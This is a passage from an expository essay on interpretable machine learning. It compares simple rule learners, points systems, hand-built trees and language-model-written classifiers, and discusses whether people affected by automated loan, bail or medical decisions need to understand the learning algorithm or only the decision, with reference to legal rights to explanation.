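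The zigzag rule is one way to turn these shares into a tree. It starts with the highest share in the table, here the 4/4 for people without a steady job, so the first question is about jobs and "no" leads straight to a refusal. The next question must lead straight to an acceptance, so the builder looks for the highest remaining share in the other column. Savings and earlier default tie at 2/4, and the rule breaks ties at random. If it picks savings, anyone with a job and savings gets the loan, and the last question, about earlier defaults, decides the remaining cases. The result is the linear tree from before, which makes no errors.

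The MaxVal rule ranks the features by the higher of their two shares and puts the immediate decision on that side, instead of alternating. In the loan table, the higher share is always on the unfavourable side, so a single unfavourable answer is enough for a refusal. The tree accepts only applicant 1 and makes two errors.

Both rules use counts from the whole table. CART counts again within each group it creates, so its counts would show that the two people with both a job and savings repaid. Counting only once saves the builder a lot of work, but like naive Bayes, it doesn't account for how the features are related.

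The procedure for building these rules does well on the four conditions. The builder counts, ranks and lays out the questions in a fixed order, and stops when no features are left. Woike and colleagues report that even fourth graders can grasp such shares using towers of coloured cubes. But the counts don't establish that acceptances and refusals should alternate. If an officer asks why the second question has to end in an acceptance, the only answer is that alternating tends to balance the two kinds of error.

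A refinement accounts for how common each class is. If the rarer class makes up between a quarter and a half of the examples, the tree starts with one question that leads straight to the more common class. If it makes up between an eighth and a quarter, the tree starts with two such questions, and so on. After these questions, the tree alternates. For the loan table, where 3/8 repaid, this gives the same tree as the zigzag rule.

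### How accurate the trees are

On the 11 medical data sets, trees with this refinement classified more new patients correctly than the other fast-and-frugal trees, but fewer than naive Bayes. By this measure, the plain zigzag trees did no better than looking up identical patients, but they looked better when Woike and colleagues considered missed diseases and false alarms separately.

Laskey and Martignon (2014) used the same data sets to compare the trees with CART and logistic regression. According to Woike and colleagues, naive Bayes beat both of these more complicated learners when trained on 15%, 50% or 90% of the examples. With 15%, a variant of the refined tree also beat both. *Fast and frugal trees for Decision Making*, by Martignon, Erickson and colleagues, reports average accuracies between 72% and 80% for all five methods it compares, so the differences are modest.

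The trees can also fail badly. Woike and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which artificial venture capitalists judged business plans and learned from the results. A fast-and-frugal tree did better than logistic regression, CART and a simple sum with equal weights when a few features were much more informative than the rest. But its performance was "miserable" when all features were equally informative, and the simple sum did best.

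This is because each fast-and-frugal tree makes the same decisions as a weighted sum in which every weight is larger than all later weights put together. For the loan tree, the weights could be 4 for a job, 2 for savings and 1 for no earlier default, with a loan for anyone who scores more than 4. Savings and a clean record together cannot make up for the lack of a job. This is sensible if having a job matters far more than the other two, but it wastes information if all three matter equally.

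Researchers have since adapted the trees to other tasks, usually using a computer to build them. In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2018), trees of at most five lines predicted software defects better than the best existing methods. *Can You Explain That, Better?* (2018) describes a similar learner that builds a four-question tree with each of the 16 possible arrangements of exits and keeps the one that does best on the training data. The officer would have to trust the computer to build the trees, but "we tried 16 trees and this one did best" is as easy to understand as 1R's comparison of features. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) used fast-and-frugal trees to choose treatments. Its greedy learner creates two candidate trees at each step, with the exit on opposite sides, and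 picks the best tree at the end.

Simplicity can also be a social disadvantage. Woike and colleagues mention doctors who used simple rules but pretended to use more sophisticated ones, because they expected patients to distrust simple ones.

### Select, regress and round

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a way of making points systems that people can apply in their heads. It has three steps:

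1. Select a small number of features, *k*, by adding them one at a time to a regression.
2. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty that can push weights to exactly zero (the lasso).
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest has size *M*, then round them to whole numbers.

The third step is easy to try on the loan table. Least squares gave weights of 0.75 for a job, 0.25 for savings and −0.25 for an earlier default. Lasso weights would be somewhat different, but rounding works the same way:

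| *M* | Job | Savings | Earlier default | Errors with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With *M* = 1, rounding removes savings and earlier defaults, and what remains is 1R's rule.

Jung and colleagues developed the method with a study of bail decisions. American judges decide whether defendants can go home before their trial or must first post bail, and one reason for requiring bail is the risk that they won't come back to court. The data covered 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large city. The researchers chose two features known to be informative, age and earlier failures to appear in court, so the first step was unnecessary. An ordinary logistic regression, scaled to *M* = 10, gave these points:

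| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One possible rule is to release everyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who once missed a court date has 8 points and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record has 12 and must post bail. Anyone can see from the table that the rule releases all defendants over 50, however many court dates they missed, and can object to this.

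The judges released 69% of defendants without bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the two-feature rule would release 84%, while raising the share of all defendants who fail to appear only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 1,000 trees and all 64 available features did almost exactly as well as the rule.

These are estimates because nobody knows whether a defendant who had to post bail would have appeared in court without it, just as a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. They also checked how much the estimates would change if judges had noticed something that the records leave out, such as a sympathetic manner. Even when they assumed that this factor doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, the estimates typically changed by only half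 a percentage point.

### The step that users can't follow

Jung and colleagues say that practitioners with basic statistical knowledge can carry out the method. They can run it because free software does the difficult parts, but following how it works is harder. The lasso program tries 1,000 penalty sizes and tests them by dividing the data into ten parts. The selection step also consists of regressions, so an officer who doesn't know how regression works can check only the rounding.

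As with 1R, whether the procedure counts as linear depends on the level of detail. "Select, regress, round" is a fixed sequence, but it leaves out the choices and repetitions within the first two steps. A judge who wants to know why one missed court date is worth 6 points would have to look inside the regression. The judge could still count how often defendants of each age and record failed to appear, and see whether the points roughly follow these rates. This would be a useful check on the result, but it wouldn't explain how the program found the points.

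Jung and colleagues measured performance on 22 public data sets by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class higher than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. In the loan table, there are 15 ways to pair someone who repaid with someone who didn't. 1R's rule ranks 12 of these pairs correctly and ties on the other three, so its AUC is 13.5/15, or 90%.

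Rules with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression with all the features (38 on average). Random forests reached 92%. The researchers chose tasks that a person could plausibly learn to do with the given features and left out others, such as recognising images from pixels, where the gap could be much wider.

They also compared their rules with Ustun and Rudin's SLIM, which searches for the most accurate whole-number weights. SLIM had up to six hours per model and found a provably optimal solution for seven of the 22 data sets. Both methods were 86% accurate on average, and their results were nearly identical even on those seven. So the stricter justification for SLIM's weights brought no noticeable gain in accuracy.

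To explain why rounding does so little harm, Jung and colleagues treat it, together with the dropped features, as random noise added to the original scores. If the original scores are normally distributed in each class with equal variance, then

AUC after simplifying = Φ(Φ⁻¹(original AUC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. The researchers call the two AUCs comparable as long as γ is at most 1. That seems generous, since with γ = 1 an AUC of 90% falls to 82%. With γ = 0.2, it falls only to 88%.

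### Letting people build the tree

A person can also make decisions in place of the learner. In *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000), users build decision trees on a screen. The user picks two features, sees the training examples as points on a graph and draws a shape around some of them, which splits the examples into those inside and those outside. The user can then split each group in the same way. According to documentation from the software company Pentaho, the user can also hand any part of the tree over to an ordinary learner.

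Ware and colleagues found that even people without expert knowledge often built good classifiers when a few features were enough to predict the class well. Standard learners did better when the class depended on a combination of many features. In the game of matching pennies, for example, a user who plots one coin against the other sees immediately that matching coins win, which a greedy learner misses at its first split. But if the result depended on three coins together, no graph of two features would show the pattern.

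Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022) describe a similar teaching tool, Arbor, in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*. In their example, a fictional doctor uses real records of 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks, to build a tree for deciding who should go to the coronary care unit. One feature is whether the ST segment, part of the electrocardiogram trace, is elevated.

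| Who goes to coronary care | Patients sent | Heart attacks among them | Heart attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 89 | 15 | 0 |
| patients with chest pain | 50 | 12 | 3 |
| patients with an elevated ST segment | 33 | 13 | 2 |
| patients with either | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| patients with an elevated ST segment, or with chest pain and another typical symptom | 50 | 15 | 0 |

The doctor starts with the ST segment because it gives the fewest false alarms. She adds chest pain to catch the two missed heart attacks, then the other symptoms to bring the number of patients down again. She could also try giving regular hospital beds to the ten patients with an elevated ST segment and no chest pain, but three of them had heart attacks. The tree's perfect record is on the patients she used to build it, so it is a poor guide to how many heart attacks the tree would miss in future.

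A doctor who builds such a tree knows why she chose each question and why she stopped, but her patients know only what she tells them. Another doctor who cared more about missed heart attacks might have started with a different question, and the table of patients wouldn't show which doctor was right. This makes a hand-built tree harder for outsiders to follow than 1R, which gives the same answer for the same table unless there is a tie. Martignon and colleagues argue that a doctor who has built trees herself is better able to explain one to a patient, or to question it, but they didn't test this.

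### Correcting a classifier that counts words

In the approach that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call explanatory debugging, a program shows users what it has learned, and they correct it directly. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders by naive Bayes. For each folder, it estimates how likely each word is:

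(occurrences of the word in the folder + 1) / (occurrences of all words in the folder + number of different words)

The program multiplies these estimates for the words in a new message, then multiplies the result by the folder's share of all messages sorted so far. A panel shows the user which words in a message counted towards which folder, how many messages each folder contains, and how the two combine. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word more important. Dragging the bar replaces the +1 in the formula with a larger number, as if the word had occurred more often in that folder, so the correction takes the same form as the evidence the program learned from.

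In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had half an hour to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. They started with five examples of each and 1,185 unsorted messages. Forty used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only put messages into folders.

Afterwards, everyone took a test that came close to measuring whether they understood the learning itself. They saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and were to assume that the program had learned only from these. They then had to say how it would classify 12 new messages, and why. The researchers marked only the reasons.

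| What decided the classification | Maximum score | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| obvious words, such as the name of the sport | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| words with no evident link to the sport | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| the number of messages in each folder | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The total was 52% higher with explanations, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the words with no evident link. Part of the gain may be due to the test, because people who had used the full program could also see a list of important words while they answered. The others had to find the words in the three messages.

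Most people in both groups got no points for the sizes of the folders. This part of naive Bayes is easy to overlook, but it changes the decision for applicant 4 in the loan table. Without the shares of applicants who repaid (3/8) and did not repay (5/8), the products would be 0.111 for "repaid" and 0.072 for "not repaid", and the bank would grant the loan. An applicant who understood only how the features count would therefore predict the wrong decision.

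### Better corrections, but not always a better classifier

Kulesza and colleagues measured the finished classifiers by their F1 score, which is 1 if a classifier finds every message on a topic and never includes a wrong one. Each correction raised the score by an average of 0.34 percentage points for people with the full program, compared with 0.16 for people who could only sort messages. After half an hour, people with the full program had classifiers that scored 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the others, although they had sorted only 47 messages each and the others had sorted 182. They didn't find the task more work than the others did.

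These classifiers used only a limited list of words, which started at ten to keep the explanations short. When the researchers retrained them with all the words in the sorted messages, the people who had only sorted messages had the better classifiers, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.87. But they had supplied almost four times as many examples, and their classifiers were never better after the same number of actions. If sorting messages is quick, having people sort many of them without giving any explanations may be better for accuracy.

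The experiment also can't show that understanding made the corrections better, because the first group both saw the explanations and could edit words. People with higher test scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

### When a simple procedure costs accuracy

Most of these learners look at one feature at a time, so they do badly when the class depends on a combination of features. Given enough games of matching pennies, for example, 1R, naive Bayes and select-regress-and-round would all rely on the cheering and be right only 70% of the time. Chess endgames are a real example, because their outcome depends on the pieces' relative positions, and 1R was more than 30 points behind on them.

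The amount of data matters too. A complicated learner easily fits chance patterns when there are few examples, which helps to explain why naive Bayes and a simple tree could beat CART and logistic regression on small medical data sets. With many examples, it keeps improving, while a simple learner is limited by its assumptions. A bank with a few hundred old loans may therefore lose no accuracy by choosing a procedure its officers can follow, but one with millions has more reason to test a stronger learner as well. Even so, the bail study found no loss of accuracy with tens of thousands of training cases, because two features carried almost all the information.

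These methods mostly keep a linear order but only partly meet the first condition, that users should understand the steps. In select-regress-and-round, few users could even say what the regression does. Naive Bayes and the fast-and-frugal trees use only operations that a schoolchild could carry out, but the justification for those operations is the assumption that features are independent, which is usually false. The officer can check every count by hand, but the best argument for combining the counts this way is that it has worked on other data.

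## Whether users need to understand the learning algorithm

Someone who has been refused a loan may not care whether the bank used 1R, naive Bayes or a decision tree. The choice can still matter to them, because these learners can treat the same person differently after training on the same old loans. This is the starting point of an argument that some users need to understand the learner as well as the classifier:

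1. Many different classifiers fit the same data about equally well.
2. So the data don't settle which of them the bank ends up with. The learner's choices do.
3. Those choices change the outcome for some people.
4. The finished classifier contains no trace of them.
5. Anyone who has to answer for a decision, or who wants to contest it, needs to know what settled it.

### Many classifiers for the same data

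Leo Breiman called the first premise the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. A problem's Rashomon set contains all classifiers whose error is close to the lowest possible. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Breiman thought this set might be large for many problems.

Counting the possible classifiers shows why. The loan table contains all eight kinds of applicant, so only one of the 256 possible classifiers gets every one right. If one kind were missing, two classifiers would fit the remaining seven perfectly, and each further missing kind would double the number. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of applicant. A bank with 500 old loans has no data on at least 524 of them, so at least 2⁵²⁴ classifiers share the lowest possible error on its data.

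Most of these classifiers are absurd, and no learner would return them. But a learner avoids them by considering only one kind of classifier, such as short lists of rules or weighted sums, and the data doesn't determine which kind to consider.

Sensible classifiers also make different predictions. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten standard learners with a new one on medical records. In one task, the learners trained on 3,000 people to predict depression from blood measurements. Two of the learners return models that people can read. One is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per feature, and the other is a piecewise linear regression. On 1,000 new people, half of them with depression, both were right 65.2% of the time. But the boosting machine was right for 65.1% of the people with depression and 65.3% of those without, compared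 with 59.9% and 70.5% for the regression.

So the two must have disagreed about at least 52 of the 1,000 people. The true number is probably higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these percentages. On a second task, with critical care patients, a neural network and a set of boosted trees were 74.4% and 74.9% accurate, but disagreed about at least 139 patients in 1,000. Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off, since every learner classified a case as positive above a probability of 50%. Other cut-offs might have brought the two closer together, but a designer would have had to choose them.

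### Choices that leave no trace

Applicants 2 and 3, whose loans depended on a tie-break, are a small example of the third and fourth premises. A more common choice is how to handle rare cases. Tax evaders and fraudsters make up a tiny share of the records, and a classifier trained on them in their true proportion may hardly ever predict fraud. De Laat (2017) explains in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that designers therefore often delete some ordinary cases or add artificial cases that resemble the rare ones.

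Xu and colleagues measured how much the proportion matters. They trained XGBoost, a widely used learning algorithm that combines many small decision trees, on data from 1,000 critical care patients each time, and changed only the proportion.

| Positive to negative cases in training | Positive cases recognised | Negative cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 92% | 46% |
| 2 to 1 | 82% | 68% |
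| 1 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 to 2 | 60% | 89% |
| 1 to 5 | 33% | 97% |
| 1 to 10 | 18% | 98% |

None of these rows is wrong in itself. If positive cases really are rare, a classifier that seldom predicts them may make the fewest mistakes. But a patient can't tell from the trees which mix the designer used, or that a different mix would have changed the prediction.

### Who needs to know

The fifth premise is the weakest, because it doesn't specify how much anyone needs to know. Applicant 3 would want to hear that an equally good tree would have granted the loan. The bank can tell them this in one sentence, and they can understand it without knowing what Gini impurity is. But before the bank can tell them, somebody has to know that the learner breaks ties, and where. The argument therefore makes a strong case that designers and auditors need to understand the learner, and a much weaker one that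 applicants do.

De Laat reaches a similar division by considering accountability. In decisions of this kind, people collect data, build a model and then use it. To account properly for the use of a profile, they must explain how it came about, which they can't do without the data, so disclosure makes sense only if it covers all three phases. But publishing everything could expose private data, help people game the system and take away companies' competitive advantage, and the public might still not understand the model. For the time being, de Laat would give full access only to oversight bodies, such as a branch of government or an independent panel of experts.

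### Classifiers that nobody has read yet

Lipton values algorithmic transparency because some systems retrain themselves on new data without human supervision, so even a user who reads classifiers carefully may not have read the one in use. If a bank's program learns a new rule every night and applies it in the morning, the loan officer may have read last month's rule but not today's. Anything the officer knows about a new rule in advance has to come from understanding the learning algorithm.

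An officer who understands 1R can predict quite a lot about the rule it will learn from any new set of loans. The rule will use a single feature, and it will make no more errors on those loans than a rule based on any other feature. With least squares, the officer knows there will be exactly one best set of weights, unless some features duplicate others. That is reassuring, but the weights can still be surprising. At the bank's second branch, the weight for savings was negative.

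Planners have the same difficulty with software that works out production schedules. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, describe workers who get a different kind of plan today than they had yesterday and want to know when they will have to work overtime. They propose restricting the result in advance by having the software prepare a few plans and a small decision tree that assigns one of them to each possible situation. A bank could similarly restrict its nightly learner, for instance by letting it change the thresholds in a rule but not the features. The officer would then know most of tomorrow's rule today, without understanding how the program sets the thresholds.

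### If people can read the rule, does its origin matter?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to develop CORELS, has long argued for readable classifiers in courts, hospitals and banks. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the usual alternative of training an opaque classifier and then a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't always agree with the first, because then the first would be unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Even a model that agrees almost perfectly may use different features. For example, age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so the second model might attribute a prediction to a defendant's race even though the classifier doesn't use race.

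People can understand a readable classifier by reading it, without a separate explanation. This suggests a reply to the argument from hidden choices, which is that it doesn't matter how anyone found a rule if people can check it directly.

Rudin's main example supports this. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, a list that CORELS learned has similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see at once that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that without knowing how CORELS searches. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Experts designed COMPAS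 by hand, so its opacity doesn't come from machine learning.

Reading a classifier can also expose mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and starting again. *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that a readable classifier lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

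Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that opacity often lies in the model family rather than in the learning algorithm. They want to use sophisticated methods such as deep learning and evolutionary algorithms to produce readable classifiers. On this view, an opaque learner is acceptable if people can read the classifier it returns.

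The Rashomon effect helps this programme, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a result that a large Rashomon set is more likely to include readable classifiers. But it also raises a problem for the reply, because the set may include many readable classifiers, and a person who reads one doesn't see the others. The rule for men aged 18 to 20 is an example. Rudin lists sex as an optional factor, which suggests that a list without it would do about as well. A man of 19 can see that the list treats him differently from a woman of his age, but he can't see that the designer could have avoided this.

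Rudin's side correctly answers that a challenger can object to the use of sex without knowing about any alternative, and that if somebody proposes one, anyone with the data can count its errors. A challenger to a readable rule should therefore ask for the data and the standard of comparison, which are more useful than an account of the learner's steps. However, the challenger has to think of the alternative first, while the designer may have already seen it.

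### Rules written by a language model

Recent learners put the reply to a harder test, because they return readable rules and rely on a large language model to write them. Medical Heuristic Learning, the new learner that Xu and colleagues propose, works like this:

1. A program calculates statistics for each feature, such as its average and how strongly it is associated with the disease.
2. A language model sees only the names of the features and a description of the task. For each feature it gives the relationship it expects, a medical reason, a threshold, and its confidence (high, medium or low).
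3. From both tables, the language model writes a first classifier as a short computer program, either a series of if-then rules or a points system. Every branch has a comment with the medical reason or the intention behind it.
4. The program classifies the training patients. The language model then sees a random sample of the mistakes, a sample of the patients whom the last change made wrong, and all earlier versions. It may adjust one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove at most two rules.
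5. This repeats until the rounds run out or the language model fails to produce a valid program after several attempts. Every valid version stays on file, even if it is worse than the one before.
6. The version that does best on a separate set of patients becomes the classifier. The designer ranks the measures of success beforehand, and a lower one counts only if the higher ones are tied.

The language model doesn't classify any patients itself. A hospital that has the program can run it without the language model, and a doctor can work through it with pencil and paper.

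In one run on critical care data, the first version correctly classified about 95% of the positive cases but only 15% of the negative ones, so it labelled nearly everyone positive. Later versions corrected this in small steps, and the tenth became the classifier.

The table compares average accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Training patients | Medical Heuristic Learning | CORELS | Best of the ten standard learners |
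|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Depression | 100 | 54.8% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 50.9% | 58.2% |
| Critical care | 100 | 70.0% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| Critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.8% |

The method is impressive with ten critical care patients, presumably because the language model already contains some medical knowledge. With more data, it falls behind. Xu and colleagues emphasise its F1 score, which looks better, but a classifier can raise its F1 by labelling most people ill. On these test sets, labelling everyone ill gives an F1 of 0.667, more than the 0.623 that the method reached on depression with ten training patients.

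On the critical care data, it was the only method that correctly classified more than 40% of each class when one class was fifty times as common as the other in training. On the depression data with 3,000 training patients, it too failed at that ratio and classified most people as ill.

### What the audit trail shows

A hospital that uses this method has far more documents than one that uses CART. Its staff can read the statistics, the medical table, every version of the program, the language model's comments on each change, and the scores.

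These records do explain the last step. The tenth version was chosen because it scored best on the separate patients, which anyone with the data can confirm. The records also show which changes made the classifier worse. In terms of the four conditions, the order of the steps, the final selection and the stopping are easy to follow.

The steps where the language model writes or changes a rule are hard to understand. For example, the file gives a reason for lowering the blood pressure threshold and leaving age alone, but the language model wrote that reason along with the change, and it may not be the real cause. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) make the same point in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* about language models that write out their reasoning before they classify something. The software checks that the program has valid syntax and loads, but not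 whether the medical reasons are correct.

One experiment suggests that the medical reasons may matter less than the comments imply. With 3,000 critical care patients, the method was 70.5% accurate with both tables and 71.2% accurate without the medical one. The language model could still use what it knew about the features from their names, so medical knowledge may still have affected the rules. But a doctor who reads a persuasive reason next to a rule shouldn't assume that it explains why the rule is there.

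The file also contains nothing about rules that the language model never proposed. Xu and colleagues repeated the training with seven language models or settings, and the results on depression show how much that omission can matter. The finished programs called about 85% of the people in the test depressed with GPT-5.5, and about 61% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The F1 scores were close, at 0.664 and 0.645, but the programs must have disagreed about at least 244 people in 1,000. Part of the difference shows up in accuracy, which was 54.5% with GPT-5.5 and 60.6% with Gemini. But the programs from GPT-5.5 and one version of DeepSeek disagreed about at least 104 people, even though their accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point.

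Rudin could reply that people can find these differences by checking the classifier. They can, but only by running it on cases with known outcomes, because few readers could tell from a page of thresholds that a program will classify 85% of people as depressed.

Butler and colleagues found a similar problem in credit data. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge directly which borrowers were likely to default on a loan secured on their home. It was right 50.7% of the time and classified between 77% and 85% of the borrowers as risky.

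In their own method, the language model writes ten yes-or-no questions and answers them for each borrower, and logistic regression weighs the answers. After each round, the model is given the questions that helped and the borrowers the classifier got wrong, and it replaces the useless questions. A new set of questions is kept only if it scores better in cross-validation. This raised accuracy on the test borrowers from 65.3% with the first set to 69.0% with the last. The last set kept only two of the original ten questions, and a borrower who reads it doesn't see the eight that were replaced.

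The weights are as easy to read as in any linear model, but the language model still answers the questions about each new borrower, and a wrong answer directly affects the sum. Some questions are easy to check, such as whether a borrower has at least one account more than 60 days overdue. Vaguer questions can have answers that nobody can explain, even when the weights are readable.

Visible changes help with Lipton's problem of retraining. Xu and colleagues imagined a hospital that switches from recording one set of sepsis signs to another. The language model revised the old program using data from 40 new patients, and a doctor could see which lines had changed. But the revised program was only 58.9% accurate, compared with 65.5% for a small neural network that also continued from its earlier training.

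### What a guarantee can replace

Another reply is that users don't need to follow the steps if they have a guarantee about the result. Someone who knows that CORELS has returned the best possible rule list doesn't have to examine millions of bounds.

A guarantee of this kind is always relative to an objective. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the general form: the learner minimises

average loss + *C* × interpretability penalty

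within whatever limits the designer sets on the form of the classifier. The designer chooses how to measure the loss, what to penalise and how large *C* should be. No list of possible penalties can be complete, because what makes a classifier readable differs from one field to another. A proof of optimality shows that no permitted classifier has a lower total, but it doesn't show that this is the right total to minimise.

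The loan table shows what this means for one person. Suppose every condition in a list adds 0.6 to the total, and the bank compares two ways of counting mistakes. The first counts refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one as 1 each. The second counts a bad loan as 5.

| Whom the bank lends to | Mistake | Conditions | Total if every mistake costs 1 | Total if a bad loan costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
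| everyone with a steady job | lends to applicant 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| people with a steady job and savings | refuses applicant 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| people with a steady job and either savings or no earlier default | none | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If all mistakes count equally, the best rule list grants applicant 4 a loan. If a bad loan counts five times as much as a wrongly refused customer, the best list refuses the loan. CORELS-style bounds could prove either list optimal for its weighting, so the proof can't establish whether applicant 4 should get the loan. The applicant might reasonably ask why a bad loan counts as much as five wrongly refused customers.

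To a user who rejects the objective, then, the guarantee shows only that no other list does better by that objective. This is still useful, because a loan officer, a regulator and an applicants' association can all argue about a single formula instead of millions of steps. The guarantee also rules out the possibility that the program stopped too early or overlooked a better list.

A guarantee is also of little use to people who can't understand it. Goerigk and Hartisch point out that software can prove its solutions optimal, but the proof is usually in mathematical language that only experts can read, and the experts already trust the process. Anyone can compare two given solutions, but most people who ask "why this one?" have no second solution in mind. Goerigk and Hartisch therefore give users a small decision tree, and they explicitly make no claim that their method for finding it is interpretable.

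Finally, other classifiers may do as well as an optimal one, or almost as well. Four lists tied for first place in the earlier search of the loan table, and on real data thousands may be worse by less than one loan. For people whom these lists treat differently, a proof that the bank's list is optimal is a correct but very weak reason for the decision.

### Explaining the decision instead

Pégny and Ibnouhsein would prioritize something other than teaching users about learning algorithms. They distinguish understanding a procedure as a whole from understanding one of its outputs, and make two claims that count against such teaching.

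One argument is that designers already understand how they build a classifier, since they can trace every stage through the code and its logs. They also know what a method can and can't do. For example, they know that a simple logistic regression won't find a circular boundary between two classes, because it can only draw straight lines. Pégny and Ibnouhsein admit that designers often choose settings by rules of thumb, but think this is a problem only when someone has to explain an output.

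The other claim is that people who ask for an explanation nearly always want to know about their own case. Someone who has been refused a benefit wants a simple criterion that they can check, act on or appeal against, rather than an explanation of the legal basis of social security. The office can usually give them that criterion by quoting the relevant rule.

The claim about designers was reasonable for the learning algorithms of 2018, although a log of every step doesn't explain why the algorithm produced a particular result. The claim fits Medical Heuristic Learning less well, because the designer can trace every prompt and version but doesn't understand how the language model chooses a change in the way they understand how logistic regression draws a line.

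The claim about what people want is probably right for most people, though Pégny and Ibnouhsein cite no survey. They concede that some requests require an explanation of the procedure. These requests may be rare but still matter a great deal, because a court or a journalist who discovers a bad choice in the training can help everyone it affected. An explanation of a single decision can't reveal such a choice. "You have no savings" is a true and useful answer to applicant 3, who can start saving, but it doesn't show that the tie-break could have gone the other way.

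A single explanation can be both true and misleading. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers lenders who use readable classifiers but want to keep them secret. If such a lender gave every refused applicant the exact rule, a competitor could submit invented applications and reconstruct the classifier. Zhong and colleagues therefore let the lender add conditions to the explanation, which counts as faithful as long as it includes every condition of a rule that led to the refusal. The program picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people as possible.

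Suppose the bank refuses everyone without a steady job. It could tell applicant 8, who has no job, no savings and an earlier default: "We refused you because you have no steady job and no savings." The bank does refuse everyone who fits this description. But applicant 8 might spend a year saving and then find that the bank also refuses applicants 5 and 6, who have savings. Zhong and colleagues defend such explanations on the grounds that the lender could have split its rule into two, one for people with savings and one for people without, and then quoted the one that applied. The logic is sound, but it shows that a readable classifier protects applicants only if somebody outside the bank can read it.

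### Legal duties

Most legal duties concern the decision, and the duties that extend to the learner mainly benefit the authorities.

| Law | Who gets the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | the refused applicant | specific reasons for the refusal |
| French Digital Republic Act of 2016 | the person concerned, on request | the rules an office's program applies and the main features of how it applies them |
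| EU General Data Protection Regulation | the person concerned, on request | how an automated decision used their data |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | the authorities | the system's logic, its design choices and its training |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | the person affected | the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Zhong and colleagues report that Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, said in 2022 that every applicant a lender refuses has a right to a specific explanation, even if the lender doesn't understand its own algorithm. Applicants don't have a corresponding right to be told how the lender trained its classifier.

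A mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated them a poor risk. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the data protection regulation entitled the person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. Telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

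The "procedure" here is the one that turned the person's data into a credit rating. The ruling doesn't cover how a learner arrived at that procedure. The ruling would help applicant 8, who could find out that savings would have made no difference. It also means that banks that retrain their classifiers need to know which version they applied.

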